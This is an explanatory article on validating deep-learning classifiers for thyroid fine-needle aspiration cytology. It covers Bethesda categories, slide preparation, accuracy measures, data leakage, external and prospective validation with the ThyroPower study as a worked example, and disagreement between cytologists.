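# Deep learning for thyroid nodule diagnosis from fine-needle aspirates: validation across centres and generalisation

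## Thyroid nodules, fine-needle aspirates and the software that reads them

Thyroid cytology is the study of cells that a doctor draws through a fine needle from a lump in the thyroid gland, usually to find out whether the lump is cancerous. A cytologist, a pathologist who specialises in loose cells, examines them under a microscope and reports a level of suspicion. Computer programs for this task date back to the 1990s. Since about 2018 research groups have increasingly built them with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks to find useful patterns in example images without a programmer specifying them. The data sets have also grown. AI-TFNA, a system introduced in *Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* (2025), uses 20,803 samples from seven Chinese medical centres. Some of these programs do as well as cytologists on the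 slides their developers chose for testing, but before relying on one, a hospital needs to know whether it does as well with that hospital's own patients, stains and scanners.

The thyroid is a small butterfly-shaped gland in the neck. A nodule is a lesion inside it that stands out from the surrounding tissue on a scan. Mu, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global epidemiology of thyroid nodules among general population*, pooled 102 studies and estimated that about 25% of adults have a nodule. The figure depends heavily on the detection method. It was 28% across the studies that used ultrasound, whereas doctors who feel the neck by hand find nodules in only 2–6% of people, according to Slabaugh, Beltran and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of machine and deep learning to thyroid cytology and histopathology*. Nodules are more common in women than in men (37% against 23%), and prevalence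 rises with age, from 11% below 30 to 45% above 70.

Slabaugh and colleagues estimate that about 5% of thyroid nodules are cancers. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), written for a group of British specialist societies, puts the figure at fewer than 10% and adds that most of these cancers are tiny, slow-growing tumours that rarely affect survival. Papillary carcinoma makes up 70–90% of thyroid cancers and follicular carcinoma another 5–10%. Medullary and anaplastic carcinoma are much rarer.

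Doctors use ultrasound to decide which thyroid nodules to aspirate. British radiologists grade a nodule by its appearance as U2 (benign), U3 (indeterminate), U4 (suspicious) or U5 (malignant). The 2014 British guideline calls for aspiration of every nodule graded U3 or above, whatever its size. American and European schemes add a size limit, typically between 1 and 2.5 cm, with lower limits for nodules that look more suspicious. Moorthy and colleagues now bring size into British practice as well. They advise that a U3 nodule under 1 cm may be left unaspirated if the patient has no symptoms or suspicious features, and that doctors should consider aspirating one over 2 cm. Hospitals with different ultrasound rules therefore send different mixtures of nodules to their cytology laboratories.

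### The Bethesda categories

Most laboratories report a thyroid aspirate (the cells from the needle, placed on a glass slide) in one of six Bethesda categories. *The 2023 Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (Ali, Baloch and colleagues, 2023) is the current, third edition, and gives each category a single name and an average risk of cancer alongside the older range. British laboratories use a parallel scale, Thy1 to Thy5. The risks below are for adults and come from *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process* (Ribeiro, Canberk and Bongiovanni, 2026). Lobectomy removes one half of the gland, and molecular testing checks the aspirated cells for genetic changes associated with cancer.

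| Bethesda category | Name | Mean risk of malignancy (range) | Usual management |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nondiagnostic | 13% (5–20%) | Repeat aspiration under ultrasound guidance |
| II | Benign | 4% (2–7%) | Clinical and ultrasound follow-up |
| III | Atypia of undetermined significance | 22% (13–30%) | Repeat aspiration, molecular testing, diagnostic lobectomy or surveillance |
| IV | Follicular neoplasm | 30% (23–34%) | Molecular testing, diagnostic lobectomy |
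| V | Suspicious for malignancy | 74% (67–83%) | Molecular testing, lobectomy or near-total thyroidectomy |
| VI | Malignant | 97% (97–100%) | Molecular testing, lobectomy or near-total thyroidectomy |

Category I is for inadequate samples. To be adequate, a slide must show at least six groups of at least ten clearly visible follicular cells, which line the gland's hormone-making follicles. A slide with only cyst fluid is inadequate. A slide full of colloid, the protein gel stored in the follicles, can count as benign even with too few cells.

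Categories III and IV are indeterminate, and Slabaugh and colleagues estimate that 15–30% of aspirates fall into them. Cytologists have long used category III for slides they cannot place elsewhere, and they disagree considerably about what belongs in it. Ribeiro and colleagues advise keeping it to roughly 7–10% of a laboratory's aspirates. Within category III, the risk of malignancy is 36–48% when the nuclei are abnormal and 10–20% when only the arrangement of cells is unusual.

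Category IV poses a harder problem. A follicular carcinoma differs from a benign follicular adenoma in that it has broken through its capsule or into blood vessels. Loose cells cannot show this invasion, so diagnosis requires histology, the examination of tissue removed at surgery. A program that has only the aspirate must therefore rely on whatever features of the cells correlate with invasion, if any do.

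None of the risks in the table is fixed. For category IV, the mean risk of malignancy is 30% in adults and 50% in children. The European Thyroid Association asks laboratories to calculate their own risks (*2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management*).

### From the needle to the image

A conventional smear is made by spreading the aspirate, which is cells in a little blood and tissue fluid, directly on a glass slide. For a liquid-based preparation, the needle is rinsed into a vial of preservative, and a machine deposits a thin, cleaner layer of cells in a small circle on the slide. One commercial version, ThinPrep, collects the cells on a filter; another, SurePath, spins them down through a dense liquid. The smear keeps colloid texture and fine detail in the cell body, but it has clumps, overlapping cells and uneven thickness. Liquid-based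 slides are more uniform, but the process tends to scatter fragile follicular groups and makes colloid harder to see, as Negrelli, Frascarelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Thyroid Cytopathology*.

The laboratory then stains the slides. Papanicolaou stain brings out the nucleus and the texture of its chromatin, where the signs of papillary carcinoma appear. Diff-Quik, a fast stain, is better for judging how many cells there are and what their cytoplasm looks like. Haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pink and purple stain of histology, is common on cell blocks, which the laboratory makes by packing the aspirate into a pellet and slicing it like tissue. Some hospitals also use it on smears.

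A scanner photographs the finished slide at high resolution to produce a very large file called a whole-slide image. Dov, Kovalsky and colleagues (2019), in *Thyroid Cancer Malignancy Prediction From Whole Slide Cytopathology Images*, used a 40× objective at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, and a typical scan measured 150,000 by 100,000 pixels, or 15 billion pixels. Lin, Chao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Fast Screening Approach on Cytological Whole Slides for Thyroid Cancer*, scanned at 20× and got images averaging about 77,000 by 37,000 pixels.

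Focus is a particular problem in cytology because a smear has depth, and cells slightly above or below the plane of focus come out blurred. Scanner makers design mostly for histology sections, which are thin and flat. A z-stack, a set of scans at successive depths, can bring these cells into focus. Dov and colleagues recorded nine planes one micrometre apart, which brought their 908 slides to more than 20 terabytes. To keep computing time reasonable, they used only the middle plane, shrunk fourfold. Most laboratories also scan a single plane. A later section covers how accurate networks are on slides whose preparation, stain, scanner or focus differs from that of their training slides.

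### Scoring cells or scoring patches

A whole-slide image is too large to fit in the memory of the processors that run neural networks, so developers cut it up. Some classifiers score individual cells, and others score patches, which are small square tiles of the image.

*Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* describes AI-TFNA, a system in the cell-scoring family. One network finds and outlines the cells, and a second assigns each cell to a type. The slide is then represented as a set of numbers. A fixed rule, based mainly on the number of follicular cell clusters and the total cell count, picks out the category I slides, much as a cytologist's adequacy rule does. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it, sorts the rest into categories II, V or VI.

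This design lets a cytologist check the intermediate steps and see which cells the program marked as abnormal. However, experts have to label thousands of cells before training can start. Errors also carry over to later steps, so a cell that the detector misses is never counted. Counts of single cells also contain little information about how the cells are arranged, which is what distinguishes category IV, with its small, crowded follicles.

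Patch-scoring classifiers can learn from the single diagnosis per slide that hospitals already have, usually through multiple instance learning. The slide is a "bag", its patches are the "instances", and only the bag has a label. The network scores every patch, a pooling rule merges the scores into one for the slide, and training adjusts the network until slide scores agree with slide labels. The choice of pooling rule matters a lot. Taking the highest patch score fits the classical assumption that one malignant patch makes a slide malignant. A plain average weights every patch equally. Attention pooling learns a weight for each patch and takes the weighted average, and the weights also show which regions most influenced the result.

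Aspirates are poorly suited to this method. Six follicular groups can be enough for a diagnosis, but they may cover less than 0.01% of the slide, and nearly everything else is blood. *Weakly Supervised Instance Learning for Thyroid Malignancy Prediction from Whole Slide Cytopathology* (2019), by Dov's group, reports that standard multiple instance learning failed completely to predict malignancy on the group's slides because background patches far outnumbered the useful ones.

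The group's answer was to spend a little expert time on the search and none on the patches' diagnosis. An expert marked 5,461 regions containing follicular groups on 142 slides. Random patches served as counter-examples, on the reasoning that a random patch almost always shows background. A first network trained on these examples then went over each full slide and kept the patches most likely to hold follicular cells, 1,000 per slide for training and 100 for testing. A second network, g, scored each kept patch, and the slide's score was the plain average over the M patches:

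ḡ = (1/M) · [g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_M)]

A score above a chosen threshold counts as malignant. Comparing the score with a series of increasing cut-points also gives a Bethesda category from II to VI.

In training, the team compared each patch's score, rather than the pooled score, with the slide's label, as if every follicular group on a malignant slide were itself malignant. The clinical justification is that the needle samples one fairly uniform lesion. Mathematically, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so training patch by patch pushes up a lower bound on the quantity one wants to maximise. The argument works only after the background is removed, since a patch of blood from a cancer patient is not malignant in any useful sense.

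On 109 slides not used to train the networks, the predictions were comparable to those of three expert cytologists. Every patient in the collection had gone on to thyroid surgery, so the aspirates were not typical. Plain multiple instance learning failed, but later work suggests the approach can succeed. Negrelli and colleagues cite a 2025 system that combined a custom network with attention pooling and needed no marked regions. It reached 97% accuracy, though it sorted slides into only three categories, II, IV and VI.

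### Measuring accuracy

All the usual accuracy measures come from one small table, which sets the test's verdict against the reference standard, the result taken as the right answer. A cytohistological study of 99 cases, *The Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology*, supplies a handy example with cytologists in the role of the test. Categories IV to VI, for which surgery was the advice, count as positive, and II and III as negative. The study gives percentages, and these counts reproduce them:

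| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 21 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 25 |
| Test negative | 8 (false negatives) | 66 (true negatives) | 74 |
| Total | 29 | 70 | 99 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test detects, 21 of 29, or 72.4%. Specificity is the share of benign nodules that it correctly identifies as benign, 66 of 70, or 94.3%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that were right, 21 of 25, or 84%, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that were right, 66 of 74, or 89.2%. Accuracy, the share of all results that were right, is 87.9%. Sensitivity and specificity are the measures to compare between studies, because predictive values change with the proportion of cancers among the patients, which was 29% here and is nearer 5% among thyroid nodules in general.

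Each figure is an estimate from a limited number of people. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, if one repeated the study many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For 21 out of 29, the interval runs from about 54% to 85% by the common Wilson method. With ten times as many patients and the same proportion, it would run from 67% to 77%. Studies of thyroid software often have thousands of slides but only a few dozen cancers in the subgroup that matters, and the number of cancers determines the width of the interval.

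A classifier outputs a score, and its sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. Slabaugh and colleagues describe a decision-tree model, fitted to 521 cases, that predicted the Bethesda category. With category III and above counted as positive, sensitivity was 88.5% and specificity 79.7%. Raising the threshold to category IV changed these to 78.1% and 94.4%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A sample with 29 cancers and 70 benign nodules has 2,030 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that 1,827 of them are ranked correctly. Random scoring would give about 0.5. Slabaugh and colleagues list two evaluations of two-network classifiers on the 908-slide collection of Dov's group,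 with AUROCs of 0.932 and 0.870, so the figure can vary quite a bit even without a change of hospital. The AUROC also doesn't show which threshold to use.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer*, stress that results for patches, slides and patients are not interchangeable. Lin and colleagues show how much they can differ. Their program reached 99% accuracy, but this was measured by the area of the image it marked correctly as papillary carcinoma, and high accuracy is easy to reach on a slide that is mostly background. On the smears, precision (positive predictive value) was 85%. All 131 slides came from patients with papillary carcinoma, so the study does not show how often the program would wrongly flag a benign slide.

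### What the errors cost

A false negative labels a cancer as benign. The patient goes to routine follow-up, and the cancer is not diagnosed until the nodule grows or changes on ultrasound. For most papillary cancers, this delay does little harm. Francis, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer*, cite ten-year survival of 99.4% for tumours confined to the gland, 96.5% for those that have reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and 74.6% for those with distant spread. Anaplastic carcinoma, however, needs urgent treatment.

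A false positive can lead to surgery for a harmless nodule. The patient faces the risks of the operation and the distress of a suspected cancer, and in many cases needs thyroxine for life to replace the hormone the gland made.

A correct positive result can also do harm. Overdiagnosis, as strictly defined in *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (2026), is detecting a disease that would never have caused symptoms or damaged the person's health. Thyroid cancer is a well-known example. Autopsy studies find small papillary cancers in about 10% of people who died without knowing of them, and in the United States the incidence of thyroid cancer has risen by 250% since 1990 with no improvement in mortality.

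Francis and colleagues simulated the American population to estimate how many papillary cancers were overdiagnosed, counting any that the patient did not die of. They ran two extreme cases. In the first, every localised or regional tumour had the survival odds of a cancer with distant spread, which makes early diagnosis look as valuable as possible, and 72% of cases between 1991 and 2019 were still overdiagnosed. In the second, tumours grew untreated until they spread, and the figure was 94%. This definition is broad because it includes tumours that would have caused years of trouble without killing the patient, and the researchers note that untreated cancers can badly affect quality of life. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* uses a narrower definition but still cites estimates of almost half of cases in men and more than 80% in women in well-resourced regions.

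Histology labels a papillary cancer malignant whether it would have remained indolent for forty years or killed the patient. This makes classifiers hard to evaluate, because a program that detects more indolent cancers has higher sensitivity but also leads to more operations that patients may not need.

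## Internal, external and prospective validation

An AUROC or a sensitivity describes how a classifier performed on one particular set of patients. Researchers call this measurement validation and classify it by where the patients came from and when they joined the study. The term misleadingly suggests official approval. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients, instruments and working habits differ between hospitals and change over the years, so a good result in one place at one time does not establish how well the classifier will perform elsewhere or later.

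### Testing on the development hospital's own patients

The weakest test scores a classifier on the cases it learned from. This apparent performance is usually too high, because a flexible classifier partly memorises its examples. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew 500 samples of each size, from 200 to 10,000 patients, and fitted a model to each sample to predict death within 28 days. The model had four useful variables, such as age and blood pressure, and ten noise variables. Its AUROC was 0.815 when fitted to all the patients, but in small samples its apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

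Internal validation tests a classifier on patients who come from the same source as the training patients but were not used in training. The simplest method is a random split, for example 80% of patients for training and 20% for testing. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into k groups, usually five or ten, and train k times, leaving out a different group for testing each time. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the original patients, with repeats allowed, and reruns the whole development on each. Developers average the gap between each model's score on its own sample and its score on the original data, and subtract this average, called the optimism, from the apparent performance.

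Collins and colleagues criticise the random split because it wastes data when there are few patients, adds little when there are many, and may tempt researchers to repeat it until they get a result they like. They make an exception for deep networks, which take too long to train hundreds of times, provided that both parts are very large. This exception covers most thyroid classifiers. Developers of these classifiers also need a separate group of patients for choosing settings, such as the threshold or the number of patches per slide. If they use the test patients for this, those patients become part of the training data.

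A good internal result means that the classifier has learned something that holds for new patients at the same hospital. It doesn't show whether the classifier will work at other hospitals, or whether it has learned what its developers intended. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network trained to find hip fractures on 17,587 radiographs. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a random split. This fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request. Most of the network's apparent skill came from patterns in which kinds of patients went to which machine. The random split could not reveal this because the same machines served the training and test patients.

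### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases enters training. In slide-reading software, it usually happens because one patient supplies many images. If a team cuts each thyroid slide into 1,000 patches and divides the patches at random between the training and test sets, nearly every patient will have patches in both. The network can then learn to recognise a patient by the shade of the stain, the amount of blood and the look of the cells, and repeat that patient's training label.

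Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured this effect by splitting three public collections of tissue images by patch and, separately, by patient, with 80% for training each time. One collection had 2,013 patches from 82 patients with breast tumours. Accuracy in naming which of eight tumour types a patch came from was 94% after the split by patch and 60–64% after the split by patient. On the easier task of separating benign from malignant, one of their classifiers fell from 99.7% to 94.6%. When the task was to name the organ a patch came from, accuracy stayed between 99.7% and 99.9% with either split, probably because organs look so different that recognising the patient adds nothing. If so, leakage inflates a thyroid classifier's accuracy most on the difficult slides in categories III and IV.

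Bussola and colleagues also describe a check that any group can run. They shuffle the diagnoses among patients, giving all of a patient's patches the same random label. The labels then have no real relationship to the images, so a classifier should score at chance level. If it scores higher, information is leaking.

Classifiers that score single cells have the same problem. *MalariaNet* criticises the way most researchers split a widely used set of 27,558 blood cells, cut from about 200 slides, by cell. Splitting by slide is better but still insufficient, since one aspirate often fills several slides and one patient may have two nodules. The data should therefore be split by patient, with all of a patient's cells, patches, slides and nodules on the same side. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* adds that the split has to come before any other step, including cutting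 the patches and evening out the stain colours. Readers often cannot check whether a team did this. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* describes an attempt to reproduce published slide classifiers, in which none of the original papers gave enough detail to rule out leakage.

### Later patients and other hospitals

Temporal validation tests the classifier at the same hospital on patients from a different period, normally a later one. It can reveal the effects of a new scanner, a new cytologist or a change in which patients come for aspiration. Geographical validation tests the classifier at other hospitals, where more things differ at once. Domain validation goes furthest by testing it on a different kind of patient, such as children when the classifier was developed only on adults. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation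 of clinical prediction rules* gives the principle that the more the test patients differ from the development patients, the stronger the test.

Statisticians disagree about what counts as external validation. Van Calster and colleagues include tests on patients from a later period at the same hospital. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* places such tests halfway between internal and external validation. Here, external validation means a test on patients from a centre that contributed nothing to development. AI-TFNA, for example, was tested on an external cohort of 2,153 samples. An external test can show that a classifier's performance does not depend on one laboratory's practices, but not that it will work at every other laboratory.

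In prospective validation, the developers fix the classifier, its threshold and the rules of the test before enrolling patients, so they cannot drop awkward slides or move the threshold after seeing the results. A prospective test can still take place entirely at the development hospital, and its patients can still be unusual. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, give the example of a protein test on thyroid aspirates. Its developers collected 294 nodules prospectively at nine centres but analysed only nodules that went on to surgery, and most nodules are never operated on. Prospective tests at several hospitals are rare throughout pathology AI, according to reviews that *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites.

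A multicentre study can still be an internal test. If researchers pool patients from several hospitals and split them at random, every hospital contributes to both the training and test sets. Li and Wang describe a study of this kind, which used ultrasound to predict a mutation common in papillary carcinoma. It pooled 138 patients from two institutions, trained on 96 and tested on 42, and reported an AUROC of 0.98 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.00). Both institutions had supplied training patients. In a held-out design, one or more hospitals contribute only test patients.

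Splitting by patient does not solve this problem. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined test sets built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tumour slides. In one of them, the training and test parts had no patients in common, but every institution in the test part had also supplied training slides. The team then compared slides using TITAN, a network that turns a whole slide into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity between these lists, where 1 means identical direction, was 0.23 for slides from different institutions, 0.74 for different patients at the same institution and 0.90 for slides from the same patient. By this measure, two slides from the same institution are almost as alike as two from the same patient. Part of the effect probably comes from the tissue, since each institution code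 in the archive covers a single tumour type. Thyroid aspirates from a single laboratory are also all of one tissue, so the comparable figure for them could be lower.

### Leave-one-centre-out testing

A model tested on a single held-out hospital may do well only because that hospital happened to be easy. Leave-one-centre-out testing reduces this risk by holding out each hospital in turn. With 20 hospitals, the developers train on 19, test on the remaining one, and repeat. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation and prefer it to setting aside a few hospitals at the start, because every patient contributes to the final model and every hospital gives a separate result.

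*International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for thyroid researchers. The team collected 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. They used one centre for training only, because it had just 57 cases, eight of them malignant. For each of the other 19, they trained a new network on the remaining centres, chose its learning rate on a random tenth of the training cases, and tested it on the centre left out. This gave 2,660 test cases in total. They also asked 66 doctors to judge the same images, excluding cases from each doctor's own hospital.

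The networks had a sensitivity of 84.9% and a specificity of 87.3%, against 82.4% and 82.7% for the 33 experts. The researchers also compared F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, at each hospital. The networks did better than the experts at every centre except Monza and Cagliari, which a single pooled figure would not have shown. Christiansen and colleagues also deliberately ran the test incorrectly, by including the test centre's patients in the training cases, and the scores went up.

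Leaving out one centre at a time produces 19 networks, none of which a hospital would install, so the result describes a method of training more than a product. The developers still have to train a final network on all the data and test it. All the centres were referral centres for gynaecological ultrasound, so the design shows how the method performs at another referral centre. About 92% of the images came from one manufacturer's machines. Each centre supplied at least 50 consecutive malignant cases, together with benign cases from just before or after them, so 41% of the test tumours were malignant, a much larger share than in an ordinary clinic.

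### ThyroPower

*Deep learning models for thyroid nodules diagnosis of fine-needle aspiration biopsy* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is the largest thyroid study to include both held-out hospitals and a prospective arm. Their system, ThyroPower, scores patches and combines the outputs of several networks into a Bethesda result for the slide. They trained it on 11,254 whole-slide images from 4,037 patients, and cytologists marked cells on selected slides using the 2017 Bethesda system.

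The retrospective test used 5,638 slides from 2,914 patients at four Chinese hospitals. Wang and colleagues call the results from Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou internal validation, which implies that the model was developed there. The other three hospitals provided external validation. The training and retrospective sets cover patients who entered between January 2016 and August 2022. For the prospective arm, the team recruited 469 patients with 537 nodules at Sun Yat-sen Memorial between August 2022 and January 2023.

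The study reports two AUROCs for each hospital. They measure how well the program separates benign slides from those in categories III to VI ("III and above") and from those in categories V and VI ("V and above").

| Hospital | Role | III and above (95% interval) | V and above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Yat-sen Memorial, Guangzhou | Internal, retrospective | 0.930 (0.921–0.939) | 0.990 (0.986–0.995) |
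| First People's Hospital, Foshan | External, retrospective | 0.944 (0.929–0.959) | 0.988 (0.980–0.995) |
| Sichuan Cancer Hospital, Chengdu | External, retrospective | 0.939 (0.924–0.955) | 0.965 (0.953–0.977) |
| Third Affiliated Hospital, Guangzhou Medical University | External, retrospective | 0.971 (0.938–1.000) | 0.991 (0.972–1.000) |
| Sun Yat-sen Memorial, Guangzhou | Same hospital, prospective | 0.977 | 0.981 |

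These are good results, and testing at three outside hospitals is a much stronger design than a random split. Wang and colleagues also compared junior cytologists with and without the program and ran it on category III slides with known mutations; later sections cover both. Their abstract does not list the slide preparations, scanners, exclusions or threshold. Five of the 17 authors work for Cells Vision, a medical technology company in Guangzhou. Such ties are common in this field and do not make the results wrong, but Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish poor validation results for their own models, so a test by people with no stake in ThyroPower would be more convincing.

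For "III and above", the program did worst at the hospital where its developers built it, the opposite of what one would expect. A difference in the mix of slides could explain this. Slides in categories V and VI are easy to tell from benign ones, and slides in III and IV are hard. If the program uses one score throughout, its AUROC for III and above is the average of its AUROCs on the easy and hard groups, weighted by each group's share of the suspicious slides. Suppose these AUROCs were 0.99 for the easy group and 0.80 for the hard one at two hospitals. Where 70% of the suspicious slides are V or VI, the overall AUROC would be 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.933. Where 90% are, it would be 0.971. These results are close to the lowest and highest retrospective values in the table.

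The mix of cases may also explain the prospective result. For Bethesda III and above, the AUROC at Sun Yat-sen Memorial rose from 0.930 to 0.977, far above the earlier confidence interval. Models do not normally perform better on new patients. The prospective group may have included fewer difficult cases, or the slides may have been cleaner.

The prospective arm is a temporal validation rather than an external one by the definition used here, because it recruited patients at the hospital that supplied the internal results. The same laboratory presumably prepared and stained the slides. The arm can show that the program keeps working on the hospital's next patients, and its prospective recruitment guards against choosing slides with hindsight, but it provides no evidence about other hospitals. Recruitment began on the day the enrolment period for the earlier patients ended, which leaves no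 gap for finishing the program if the training slides run up to that date. The patients were new, but the dates alone do not establish that the program was final when the first of them enrolled.

### How many slides stand behind an interval

The interval for the Third Affiliated Hospital, 0.938 to 1.000, is more than three times as wide as the one for Sun Yat-sen Memorial. Its width gives a rough idea of the sample size. A standard approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, gives the standard error (SE) of an AUROC, A, from m suspicious and n benign slides:

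SE² ≈ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m · n)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), and the 95% interval is A ± 1.96 SE. The lower limit of 0.938 is 0.033 below the AUROC of 0.971, so the standard error is about 0.017. If the hospital had equal numbers of benign and suspicious slides, the formula gives about 53 of each, or about 105 slides. The upper limit would be 1.004, which is impossible, so the researchers or their software cut it off at 1.

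The same calculation gives about 3,400 slides for Sun Yat-sen Memorial and just under 1,000 each for Foshan and Chengdu. The four estimates add up to about 5,450, close to the study's 5,638 slides, so they are probably roughly right. More than half of the retrospective test therefore came from the development hospital, and only about 2% came from one of the three external hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller class, so about 50 is too few. The highest retrospective AUROC for III and above, 0.971, is compatible with a true value slightly below those for Foshan and Chengdu.

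The calculation also suggests that the intervals are too narrow. Even with the most favourable mixture of benign and suspicious slides, the formula requires about 4,400 independent cases for intervals this narrow, but the study's retrospective test had only 2,914 patients. The study appears to have counted each slide as a separate case when calculating the intervals. Slides from the same nodule provide mostly the same information, so Su and colleagues ask for intervals that account for multiple images per patient.

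### From three hospitals to the next one

A hospital thinking of buying a program like ThyroPower might reason that the program will perform well there because it had a good AUROC at three hospitals that played no part in its development. This argument needs four premises.

1. The test hospitals differ from the development hospital in the ways that the new hospital does.
2. The researchers chose their test slides in the way that slides arrive in routine work.
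3. The labels mean the same at every hospital.
4. A good AUROC carries over to good results at the threshold that the new hospital will use.

The following sections test these premises on the thyroid studies, but some weaknesses are already visible.

ThyroPower's test hospitals were not very varied. Three of the four are in Guangdong province, two of them in the same city. At the fourth, in Sichuan, the AUROC for V and above was still high, at 0.965, but clearly the lowest. The program ranked 3.5% of pairs of one sample at V or above and one below V the wrong way round there, compared with 1% at the development hospital. The cause could be the stain, the scanner, the patients or the cytologists. Three external hospitals are also too few to show how much results vary from place to place. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24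 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 0.77, and the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group should fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. A confidence interval for one hospital does not include this variation between places.

Case selection can change an AUROC while the program stays the same, as in the invented example above and in a real study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, which Van Calster and colleagues also describe. In that study, 26% of the tumours were malignant at cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. The AUROCs of the models tested ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

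ThyroPower's AUROCs measure agreement with Bethesda categories, which is a weakness because cytologists assign these categories by judgement and often disagree, especially over category III. A slide labelled suspicious in Foshan might be labelled benign in Chengdu, and the same output from the program would then be scored differently. The next section compares this kind of label with the diagnosis after surgery.

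An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If a new scanner added 0.1 to every score, the AUROC would be unchanged, but more benign slides would cross the threshold. Something similar happened over time to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2011 its AUROC in Great Britain and Ireland stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, but by the end it predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, and 2.8% did. A hospital therefore needs sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues named these two as their primary outcomes, but their abstract gives only AUROCs for the program at each of the four hospitals.

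## The reference standard: the cytologist's category or the surgical diagnosis

Calculating an AUROC requires a reference standard to determine which cases are positive. For ThyroPower, Wang and colleagues used Bethesda categories. They could instead have used histology, or years of follow-up for nodules left in place. These standards measure different things, so a program can do well against one and badly against another.

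Scoring a model against Bethesda categories measures its agreement with cytologists. Some patients in category V or VI have no cancer, and some in category II have it. Scoring the model against histology measures how well it detects cancer as pathologists define it on removed tissue, but only among patients who had surgery. For the others, follow-up serves as the reference standard, assuming that a nodule that stays the same for years is probably harmless.

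Follow-up has to be long to show that a nodule is benign. *The diagnostic value of a nomogram based on multimodal ultrasonography*, a multicentre study, counted a nodule as benign if a repeat aspirate was again category II, or if its size and ultrasound grade had not changed after at least six months. Many papillary cancers would pass the second test. Li and Wang describe 699 patients whose doctors watched small papillary cancers instead of operating, and only 68 of these cancers progressed over a median of about three and a half years. The second test would therefore mislabel most of the other 631 as benign. This error is serious if the program is meant to find cancer, but much less so if it is meant to find tumours that need treatment.

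### How often readers agree

In 2013 Cibas and colleagues compared the reports of local cytologists at 14 academic centres and 35 community practices with those of three experts. According to Hershman, in *Cytopathologic Diagnosis of Thyroid Nodules Varies Considerably*, the local cytologists and the experts chose the same Bethesda category for 64% of 336 nodules. Merging categories III, IV and V raised agreement to 74%. When the experts reread the slides more than 30 days later, without seeing their earlier answers, they repeated their own diagnosis in 60% to 83% of cases.

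Most of the local laboratories did not yet use the Bethesda system, so experts translated the written reports into categories, which may have added disagreement. The team also left out 26 nodules on which all three experts disagreed. Counting these as disagreements would lower the figure from 64% to about 59%.

Cytologists disagree more on difficult slides. Słowińska-Klencka, Klencki and colleagues (2021), in *Low reproducibility of equivocal categories of the Bethesda System*, gave five experienced cytologists from three centres the smears of 213 surgically removed nodules that routine reports had placed in categories III to V. All five chose the same category for only 31 nodules (14.6%). Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.20. It rose to 0.34 when disagreements between neighbouring categories counted less than those between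 distant ones.

Much of the disagreement was between centres. Two cytologists at the same centre agreed on 66% or 72% of nodules, depending on the pair, but one pair from different centres agreed on only 30%. One reader at centre A put 62 of the 213 nodules in category V, while the reader at centre C put five there. The proportion of malignant nodules among those that readers placed in categories IV to VI also differed, from 40% at centre A to 67% at centre B and 81% at centre C.

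Disagreement between readers is a problem for external validation. A program that copied one of the centre A readers perfectly would have an accuracy of 30% against the reader at centre C, even though both readers had at least 15 years' experience and looked at the same glass slides.

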